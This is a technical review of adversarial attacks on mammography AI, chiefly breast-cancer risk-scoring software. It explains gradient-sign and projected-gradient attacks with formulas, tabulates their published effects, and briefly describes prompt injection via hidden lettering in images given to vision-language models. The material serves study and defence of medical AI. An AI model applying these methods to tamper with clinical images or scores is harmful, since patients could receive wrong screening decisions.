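# Adversarial examples against medical imaging AI: detection, mitigation and their place in device cybersecurity

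## Mammography AI and the devices that use it

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. In screening, women without symptoms have a mammogram every year or two so that radiologists can find cancers early. Machine-learning software now analyses many of the same images. Some products help radiologists find or assess a cancer already present in the image, while others estimate a woman's chance of developing one in the coming years.

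In the United States both kinds need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA's log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), has entries through late September and shows that the list was last updated on 4 September 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the September version has 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. The count is slightly out of date and incomplete, because the newest decision on the list dates from 29 June (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026) and the FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

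Nearly all of these devices (1,553) came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 40 took the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent. Neither route requires proof that patients end up healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared by early December 2025 and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

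### The image and its path through the hospital

A standard screening exam has four images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal view shows the breast from above, and the mediolateral oblique view shows it at an angle from the side. Radiologists abbreviate the four as RCC, LCC, RMLO and LMLO, with R and L for right and left.

Each image is large, commonly around 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, because some early signs of cancer are specks of calcium a fraction of a millimetre across. Each pixel stores brightness as a single number of 12 to 16 bits, which allows 4,096 to 65,536 shades of grey, compared with 256 per colour channel in an ordinary digital photograph. A monitor shows far fewer shades than a 16-bit file can hold, and the eye can distinguish even fewer, so two mammograms can differ in millions of pixel values and look identical to the person reading them.

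Many clinics now also use digital breast tomosynthesis, or "3D mammography", in which the X-ray tube moves in an arc and a computer reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. The computer can then calculate a flat picture, called a synthetic 2D image, from the stack. A directly acquired 2D image comes from its own X-ray exposure. Some software accepts only one of these types.

The X-ray unit saves its images as DICOM files. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is both a file format and a protocol for sending the files between machines. Each file contains the pixels and a header with the patient's identity, the date, the make of the machine and the view. The files go to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and delivers them to the radiologist's screen. AI software running on a hospital server or in a cloud service usually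 gets its copy from the PACS too. Its result may come back as marks on the image, a flag in the radiologist's worklist, or a message in HL7 (Health Level Seven), the standard that hospital systems use to exchange orders, reports and results.

### From pixels to a score

The software is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer takes small patches of pixels, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Patches that match a pattern, such as an edge or a bright dot, give large sums. The next layer does the same to the first layer's sums, so it responds to combinations of patterns. After many layers, the network has reduced the image to one number, z. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts z into the score, p, which lies between 0 and 1. If z is −4, the score is about 1.8%, and if z rises to −3.5,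 the score rises to about 2.9%.

Developers set the weights by training the network on past mammograms whose outcome they know. They start with arbitrary weights, run the network on these mammograms, and measure each error with a formula called the loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common loss is −ln(p) when the woman developed cancer and −ln(1 − p) when she did not, where p is the network's score for the probability of cancer. For a woman who later had cancer, a score of 2% gives a loss of 3.9, and a score of 50% gives a loss of 0.7.

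To lower the loss, the developers' software calculates its gradient. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many images.

The same calculus works on the image. Anyone who has the network can hold its weights fixed and compute a gradient with one entry per pixel, which shows how the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Most attacks on these models use this gradient to change the pixels, which ordinary training does not do.

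### Diagnostic devices and risk-scoring devices

Diagnostic devices assess images for cancer that is already present. Detection software marks suspicious places on the image. Diagnosis software also rates how likely a finding is to be malignant, while triage software moves suspicious exams up the radiologist's list. In each case, a person looking at the same image can immediately disagree with the software.

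A risk-scoring device estimates the probability of future disease, and there is often nothing in the image to check the estimate against. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) says one such product is meant to find patients who show no apparent signs of cancer but may have an elevated risk of it within five years. A radiologist who rereads a mammogram and finds no tumour hasn't shown that the score is wrong, and even a large error would go unnoticed for years.

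The FDA (2025) created the legal category for such software on 30 May 2025, when it granted a De Novo request for Clairity's Allix5. The order defines a device that predicts future breast cancer from breast images and is "not intended to diagnose, detect, or inform the treatment of cancer". It also rules out using the result to guide the reading of the exam. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that these limits separate the product, sold as Clairity Breast, from computer-aided detection and diagnosis, which radiologists use when reading the exam.

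Allix5 already has a competitor, DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which the FDA cleared in November 2026. Mammo Risk estimates risk at three, four and five years. It reads tomosynthesis as well as 2D mammograms and works with machines from several vendors (Hall, 2026, *Mammography News*). Reading tomosynthesis widens its market considerably, since more than 90% of US mammography facilities now have the technology.

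### How Allix5 works

Allix5 accepts a narrower range of images. It needs all four standard views as directly acquired 2D images from one of two systems made by the US company Hologic, the Lorad Selenia or the Selenia Dimensions. It does not analyse synthetic images, so a clinic that has replaced direct 2D exposures with them cannot use it.

According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, the software receives DICOM files from a PACS and automatically returns its result through HL7. It has no user interface, and the result appears next to the patient's history in the clinical systems that staff already use. Clinicians are to consider it only after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram. They can then compare it with a threshold from clinical guidelines. The summary gives 1.7% and 3.0% as examples of five-year risks above which guidelines typically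 recommend extra screening or preventive measures.

The result is a percentage from 0 to 100. A score of 3% means the model predicts that three in a hundred women with similar mammogram features will be diagnosed with breast cancer or develop it within five years. Clairity trained the model on exams from 22 clinical sites, and the age breakdown in the summary adds up to about 366,000 exams. The summary describes the algorithm as a deep learning model based on computer vision but gives no further detail of its architecture.

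### What the clinical study measured

Researchers judge a detection program's scores by several measures, including sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the program flags 8 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy women. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it does not flag, is 90%. Both figures depend on the cut-off score the developer sets. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms.

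The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks women by risk, without relying on a single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

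Clairity's pivotal study, the main evidence for authorisation, was retrospective. It tested Allix5 on 77,511 past exams from 44,112 patients at five US sites that had supplied no training data, and compared the scores with the women's outcomes over five years. The AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.72), against a target of 0.64 based on the published performance of older risk models that use questionnaires and family history. An AUC of 0.70 means that a woman who developed cancer would score higher than one who did not about seven times in ten. This makes the score useful for sorting a population by risk, but a weak forecast for any one person.

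Some of that 0.70 comes from cancers that were already there, so detection and prediction are evidently harder to separate in the images than in the regulation. Excluding 439 exams in which the radiologist's reading had led to a cancer diagnosis within 90 days lowered the AUC to 0.66. Those exams were about 0.6% of the total but roughly a quarter of the 1,723 that had a cancer diagnosis within five years.

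A model can rank women correctly by risk and still give them inaccurate percentages. The percentages are well calibrated if, for example, about 3% of the women given a risk of about 3% get cancer. To test calibration, the analysts sorted the exams by score into ten equal groups and compared the average prediction in each group with the observed cancer rate, adjusted for women whose follow-up was incomplete. Results from four of the ten groups show the pattern.

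| Group, by score | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (lowest) | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| 4th | 1.68% | 1.85% | 1.68% | 1.80% |
| 7th | 2.91% | 3.20% | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| 10th (highest) | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

Allix5's predictions are close to the true risk for most women. In the group with the highest scores, excluding current cancers, it overstates risk by about half, and its labelling includes a warning to treat scores above 5% with caution. The FDA thought this would rarely change care, since a true risk of 5.7% is already well above the guideline thresholds.

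The results were weaker for some subgroups. The study did not establish that the device works for women with breast implants, and calibration did not meet the study's statistical criterion for Asian women, women under 50 or women 65 and over. When current cancers were excluded, calibration met the criterion for White patients but missed it for Black and Hispanic patients as well. The FDA's summary lists small samples, the number of statistical tests and a real lack of effectiveness as possible reasons. Sample size does little to explain the result for Black patients, who contributed 28,761 exams to that analysis, compared with 34,521 from White patients.

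The scores in the table are also close together. The fourth group's average is almost exactly the 1.7% threshold and the seventh's is just under 3.0%, so a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point is enough to move many women across a threshold that affects their care.

Some shift in the score is normal, because no two mammograms of the same woman are identical. To measure it, Clairity took the differences in position and brightness between real repeat exams and applied ten of them, picked at random, to each of 102 other exams. The score changed by an average of 0.008 and a median of 0.002, or 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to. In a second test, on 2,400 exams, Clairity replaced one image with another valid image of the same view from the same exam, and the score changed by an average of 0.0043.

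These tests cover accidental changes in positioning and exposure. Allix5's cybersecurity documents cover deliberate changes, under the term "adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a radiologist to notice, to make the software get it wrong. The alteration changes the score even though the woman's breast, and therefore the right answer, is the same.

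## What an adversarial example is and what it is not

### The formal definition

Treat a mammogram as a list of n pixel values, x, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker adds a list of changes, d, so the software receives x + d. Two limits apply. The size of d may not exceed a number called epsilon (ε), the perturbation budget, and the correct answer for x + d must still be the correct answer for x. Within those limits the attacker looks for the changes that make the loss as large as possible:

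maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack adjusts the image to raise it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presented the problem in this form, which is now the usual starting point for work on attacks and defences.

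The formula doesn't settle when an attack has succeeded. Let f be the software's answer and c the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three competing tests in the literature:

- Prediction change: the software's answer differs from the one it gave before, f(x + d) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: its answer differs from the correct answer for the original image, f(x + d) ≠ c(x).
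- Error region: its answer differs from the correct answer for the altered image, f(x + d) ≠ c(x + d).

All three tests agree if the software was right about the original image and the alteration was too small to change the correct answer. Both conditions usually hold for photographs of cats and dogs, but less reliably for breast cancer risk. Allix5's AUC of 0.70 means that it often ranks women in the wrong order even on unaltered images, so the choice of test matters more.

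### The size of a change, in grey levels

A norm turns a list of changes into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |dᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²). Most studies use one or the other, and they can rank two alterations very differently. Suppose an image has one million pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.001 gives an L2 norm of 1, and so does changing a single pixel from black to white. The L-infinity norm is 0.001 for the first alteration and 1 for the second.

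Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the L-infinity norm is the same whether a change affects one corner pixel or the entire picture.

A 12-bit mammogram has grey levels from 0 to 4,095, so multiplying an L-infinity budget by 4,095 converts it to grey levels.

| Budget (ε) | Grey levels in a 12-bit file | Grey levels in an 8-bit file |
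|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 0.0039 (1/255) | 16 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 82 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1,024 | 64 |

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the precision of the image file to decide what counts as a small change. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. A 12-bit mammogram keeps steps 16 times finer, so an attacker can change each pixel by several grey levels and still stay within one 8-bit step.

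The point at which people start to notice the changes is less certain. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, compared original and altered images side by side. They found that changes with a budget of 0.02 were subtle but visible in radiology images, and almost imperceptible in eye and pathology images. They judged this themselves on a subset of images, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. A radiologist who never sees the original may well miss more, but radiologists often adjust the contrast, which can make a difference of a few grey levels much easier to see.

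### How an attacker finds the change

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, with one entry per pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so the attacker brightens a pixel by ε if brightening raises the loss and darkens it by ε if darkening does. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. With a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%. Changes that large are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

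The gradient describes the slope only at the original image, and the slope changes as the pixels move. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Each step moves every pixel by α, which is smaller than ε, and then the attacker recalculates the gradient. The projection, Π, returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keeps every pixel between black and white. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε.

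Attackers usually repeat the procedure from several random starting points inside the budget, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that other attacks using only the gradient would be unlikely to do much better, though they accepted that a rare image with a much higher loss could exist.

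An attacker who targets a risk score will usually want to move it in a particular direction. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the score instead of the loss, adding ε times its sign to the image to raise the score or subtracting it to lower the score.

These methods tailor d to one image. *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021) describes a universal perturbation as a single d that misleads the model on most images in a data set. An attacker could calculate it once and add it to every exam they intercepted.

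### A worked example

A linear model shows how tiny changes can add up. It multiplies each pixel's value by its own weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and converts z to a probability, p, as a neural network does in its last step. The number z is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the image has one million pixels and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 of full scale, about 4 grey levels, and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, to z, so the million pixels together add 1. If the original probability was 12%, z rises from −1.99 to −0.99 and the probability rises to 27%.

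The same shift matters at the low scores typical of screening. In this model, it would raise a risk of 1.5% to 4.0%, and the opposite shift would lower a risk of 3.5% to 1.3%. Either change would move a woman across both example guideline thresholds, 1.7% and 3.0%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, about half the changes raise z, the other half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The net change in z is typically one millionth times the square root of one million, or 0.001, which moves the probability from 12% to 12.01%. The attack shifts z a thousand times as much as the noise does, although both move every pixel by 4 grey levels, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

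Converting the file to 8 bits wouldn't remove the effect, even though a change of 4 grey levels is only about a quarter of an 8-bit step. Rounding would leave roughly three in four pixels at the 8-bit value they would have had without the attack and move the rest a full step in the attacker's direction. The total change would be about the same, provided the original values are spread evenly between the steps.

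Real networks are not linear, so these figures do not predict what would happen to Allix5 or any other product. The oldest argument about why adversarial examples exist is over how closely real networks resemble the linear example.

### Why they exist

The first researchers to study adversarial examples in deep networks suspected that networks were too irregular, with tiny pockets of error scattered densely among the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too close to linear, because developers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In a linear model, changing each pixel by ε can shift the output by a total of ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so the shift can be large when n is large. When they moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the network's internal scores changed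 in nearly straight lines and its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range, which suggests that the errors are not confined to tiny pockets.

Tanay and Griffin found a gap in the argument. Increasing the number of pixels alone increases the shift caused by the attack, but also the ordinary signal that the attack has to overcome. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and retrained a linear classifier. To fool it on 99% of digits, an attacker needed an average change of about 0.16 of full scale per pixel at either size. They also built two classes of images that a linear model separates perfectly and that have no adversarial examples. One class had a black right half and the other a white one, so the only way to change the model's answer was to repaint that half.

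In their own explanation, adversarial examples arise from where the model draws the boundary between classes. Training images fill only a thin region of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly within that region and still tilt so that it passes very close to the data in directions where real images hardly vary. A small change in one of those directions then moves an image across the boundary.

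*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more directly. A typical network is made up of linear pieces, so the researchers counted how many pieces an image crosses as its pixel values change in a given direction. They found significantly more crossings in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The gradient-sign method still works well on many networks, so a rough linear approximation seems to be good enough for an attacker, even if it is not a full explanation.

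Other researchers looked for a cause in geometry. In a space with very many dimensions, most points in a large region lie close to its edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) to prove that some problems have adversarial examples whatever the classifier. Suppose a class of images is spread evenly over the space of all possible images, and the classifier assigns no more than half of that space to the class. Then at least 99.3% of the images in the class are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1, the size of the attack in the worked example.

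Real images are far from evenly spread among all possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this in three sets of colour images and found each class so tightly clustered that the guarantee became meaningless. Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. The team shrank detailed pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, trained a separate network at each size, and measured the smallest change that fooled it on 90% of images. In one network classifying vegetable-seed photographs, the average change per pixel fell from about 0.5% of full scale at the smallest size to 0.26% at the largest.

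The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for enlarged digits. Stretching a small digit adds pixels but little information, while a sharper photograph contains more real detail for a network to use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks. A full mammogram has about 75 times as many pixels as their largest images. That is a reason for concern, but their results don't cover images of that size, and many systems shrink the image before analysing it.

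#### Patterns that predict but break easily

Another explanation for adversarial examples is based on the features a model learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature, here written f, as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Many features could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training does not exclude them, because it favours anything that improves accuracy.

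They tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled. They gave each image a random new label, then added a small adversarial change that made an existing network predict that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Since the new labels didn't match what a person would see in the training images, the network must have learned from the adversarial changes, and what it learned carried over to unaltered photographs.

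This could also explain transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another, because separately trained models would pick up the same fragile patterns. The explanation applies worryingly well to risk-scoring devices, whose developers want them to find predictive patterns that radiologists can't see. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a pattern as spurious just because it looks like noise.

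Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and they cite adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights, which would make them less likely to transfer to other networks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile patterns are. They compared networks trained on images containing only these non-robust features with networks trained on the full images. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, networks that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy, while networks that learned without labels, by removing noise from images, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, they kept 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust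 features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to real information about the image. This weakens the claim that they are genuine features, but it does little to reassure a developer whose model learned from labels, as Allix5 did from women's outcomes.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, removing these features would also remove useful evidence.

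#### Too many patterns in too little space

A newer explanation is superposition, the overlap of patterns inside the network. One layer may contain far more patterns than it has numbers to represent them, so the patterns have to overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This does little harm with ordinary images, which contain few of the patterns at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many patterns so that their small effects add up on the pattern that decides the answer, just as small pixel changes add up in the linear example.

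Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial examples arise from superposition, the overlap between features when a network represents more features than it has units. In small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, those with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only by an indirect measure. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples but say their experiments can't show that it is the only one.

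The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen the robust features in advance. Adversarial training removed exactly the non-robust features, so the network had fewer features to fit in and they overlapped less. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that overlap is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. It also notes that the older explanations make few numerical predictions. For now, finding out how far a mammography model's score can move requires attacking that model.

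### What is not an adversarial example

The FDA uses the term "model evasion" for attacks on a deployed model's inputs. It covers any input that someone crafts or modifies to deceive the model. An adversarial example is narrower because the change must be limited in size and must not alter the correct answer. Several other problems also produce wrong results from medical images, and they need different tests.

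Random noise from the X-ray detector is the easiest thing to distinguish from an adversarial example, because nobody chose it and it has no consistent direction. Noise is therefore a poor test of how a model handles attacks, and training with it gives little protection against them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits in which every pixel was randomly changed by the full amount allowed to the attacker. It still misread 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

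Differences in acquisition are harder to dismiss, because a change of exposure, position or machine shifts many pixels together and its effects needn't cancel out. Clairity's repeat-exam test covers this kind of change, but randomly chosen variations show only how a model usually behaves. A model could do very well on them and still do badly on the worst case, which is what an attacker searches for.

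Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the images or labels used in training, so the finished model has the fault built in and may fail on images that nobody has altered. The terms are sometimes confused. Yilmaz (2020), in *Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier*, trained a classifier on mammograms, attacked it with the gradient-sign method, and described this as poisoning the data set. By the usual definitions it was an adversarial attack, because it changed neither the model nor its training data. Apostolidis and Papakostas mention another kind of attack, the "stealth attack", in which someone makes small changes to the AI system itself.

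Content forgery changes what the image shows, for example by removing or adding a tumour. A radiologist who then reads the image differently is reading the altered image correctly. Bortsova and colleagues treat forgery as a separate type of manipulation. They consider it less likely because a forger has to keep the result realistic and control which structures change, while adding a small, bounded amount of noise avoids both difficulties. Image generators have improved greatly since 2020, so that argument is probably weaker now.

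Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to imperceptible changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for a real product where an attacker would need a change nobody could distinguish from the original, which found no compelling case. Attackers might prefer a subtle change, but they could often succeed with an obvious one or with a different image altogether. *SoK* (2024) lists five settings, ranging from indistinguishable changes to inputs with no restrictions. A good result within some limit ε on the size of the change covers only part of that range.

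Prompt injection affects vision-language models, which take images and text together and write text such as a draft radiology report. The attacker puts an instruction where the model will read it, perhaps as small lettering in the corner of an image, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The attacker needs no gradient and no perturbation budget, because the attack works through the meaning of the words. A model that only turns four mammograms into a percentage has no instructions to override. Prompt injection and adversarial examples can overlap, because an attacker can also use gradients to find faint pixel changes that make a vision-language model behave as if it had read an instruction.

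### Three hard cases

Suppose dust on the detector raises a woman's score from 1.5% to 3.5%. The formula might count this as an adversarial example because it places no condition on the origin of d. The usual meaning excludes it, since nobody made the change on purpose. An attacker could produce identical pixels, but the risk would be different. Dust appears at some natural rate, which a large clinical study can estimate, while an attacker can cause the same failure whenever it is useful. Deliberately sticking a small object to the skin before the exam would be an attack, but a limit on the largest pixel change describes it badly. The L0 "norm", which Shafahi and colleagues also discuss, suits it better because it counts how many pixels changed, regardless of by how much.

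The second case is a fake tumour realistic enough to mislead both the radiologist and the software. Researchers have made such images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an attack on a diagnostic model. The fake counts as an adversarial example if the software is judged on whether the woman has cancer, because she does not, but not if it is judged on whether the image shows a tumour, because it does.

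Judging by the image is more practical, because the software has only the image to go on. By that standard this case is a forgery, since even a perfectly robust model should report a convincing tumour. The remedy is to check that the file is authentic. Some cases fall between a forgery and an adversarial example, such as a speck so faint that half of radiologists would call it calcium. Diochnos and colleagues mention similar experiments with images that confuse people who have little time to look, where "I don't know" would be a reasonable answer.

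In the third case, someone alters a mammogram before it reaches a risk-scoring device, and nobody will know for five years whether the woman develops cancer. The error-region test is little help because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually have no correct label for an altered image, and here they have none for the original either. Developers can attack old mammograms whose outcomes they know, but each outcome is only a yes or a no. If a woman scored 3% and stayed healthy, that doesn't prove the score wrong, because 97 in 100 women with that score should stay healthy.

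The prediction-change test works better. Changing pixels by 4 grey levels does not alter a woman's chance of cancer, and the attacker's changes carry no information about her. If the software gives 1.2% for the original and 4% for the altered copy, at least one score is wrong, and we can tell without five years of follow-up. The test can't show which score is wrong, and an attack might even make an inaccurate score more accurate.

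It also needs a tolerance, because almost any altered pixel will move a continuous score a little. A tester could count the scores that cross a guideline threshold such as 1.7%, where a woman's care might change, but a trivial shift would push a score of 1.69% over it. The tester could also check whether the score moved much further than it does between ordinary repeat exams, and could reasonably report both results.

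## What attacks have done to mammography models

Researchers began publishing attacks on mammograms in 2018, and there are still few such studies. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) describes them as scarce in breast imaging. Some tested small changes to pixels, and others tested forgeries in which an image generator adds or removes a tumour. In every study, the researchers attacked research models they had trained themselves, on between 90 and about 7,300 images.

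### Small changes to the pixels

In 2020, Yilmaz published a very small experiment with a gradient-sign attack. It used 100 images from the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM), a public collection of scanned film mammograms, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Yilmaz trained a simple network with two convolutional layers on 90 of the images and tested it on the other 10. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the model's weights and could calculate the gradient exactly.

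The network classified 70% of the unaltered test images correctly. Since 70 of the 100 images came from healthy women, a program that called every image healthy would have scored about the same. The test set had only ten images, so each one was worth ten percentage points. Yilmaz tried perturbation budgets from 0.01 upwards, where 0.01 is two or three grey levels in an 8-bit file, and accuracy fell. The altered images also became less similar to the originals on a standard measure of brightness, contrast and structure. The experiment showed that the method runs on mammograms, but not how vulnerable a competent model would be.

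Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) ran a much more informative test in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, published in a cancer informatics journal in 2022. They trained separate models to recognise cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. The mammography data were 1,696 lesions from a curated version of DDSM, with two-thirds used for training and one-third for testing. The model received a crop around each lesion, not the whole breast, and classified the lesion as malignant or not. All three models used VGG16, an established image network already trained on other images.

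The attacks were again white-box. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent with budgets of 0.002 and 0.004. The baseline is the accuracy under attack plus the drop that Joel and colleagues report. The last column gives the results after adversarial training, in which half of the images in each training batch were adversarial examples.

| Images | Before attack | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.002, after adversarial training |
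|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 86.1% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 87.2% |

Cancers and non-cancers were equally common in these data, so guessing would score about 50%. The mammography model scored only 27.7% because the attack pushed its answers in the wrong direction rather than making them random.

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change of 0.002 is about 8 grey levels in a 12-bit file and about half a level in an 8-bit file. The actual change may have been smaller, because Joel and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to have a variance of one. If they applied the 0.002 limit after rescaling, it allowed a change of at most 0.001 on the original scale.

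Adversarial training recovered 35.7 of the 48.7 percentage points of accuracy the mammography model had lost, and it helped less against larger changes to the images. The CT and MRI figures are less reliable. Joel and colleagues report gains of 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but the accuracies they list imply gains of 40.8 and 62.9. They also say that no model returned to its baseline accuracy, although the MRI model apparently did.

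In the same study, removing the 20% of test images that needed the smallest change to flip the mammography model's answer raised its accuracy on unaltered images by 3.7 points. The model was therefore more likely to get these easily flipped images wrong even without an attack. A model with many such borderline cases will look fragile under attack, and a more accurate model might have fewer of them.

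#### Are medical images easier to attack?

Joel and colleagues concluded that medical models are more vulnerable than models for everyday images. The same attack at 0.002 lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by only 4.2 points and that of a model for handwritten digits by 0.05. Making those models wrong most of the time took perturbations above 0.01 and 0.07, respectively. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, makes the same comparison with natural images and gives the same three accuracies at 0.004.

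I would not put much weight on that comparison, were it a matter of betting on a product.

The everyday images are also smaller and more numerous than the medical ones. The digit images are 28 pixels a side and the CIFAR-10 photographs are 32, and an attacker with fewer pixels may have to change each one more. The two collections contain 70,000 and 60,000 images, while the mammography model was trained on about 1,100 lesions. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

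In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet50, a standard network, to detect cancer in mammograms. They used 9,173 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and held back a fifth for testing. Their white-box attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The ordinary model's accuracy stayed above 50% until the perturbation budget reached 5, and they suggested that high-resolution mammograms are harder to attack.

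However, the two budgets are in different units. A limit of 5 per pixel makes no sense on a scale from 0 to 1, so this appears to be an L2 budget, which covers the whole image. Spread evenly over about a million pixels, an L2 change of 5 is 5 / 1,024, or 0.0049 per pixel. This equals 20 grey levels in a 12-bit file and is more than twice the change that brought Joel and colleagues' model down to 27.7%. The newer model may be somewhat sturdier, but much of its apparent robustness comes from how the budget is expressed.

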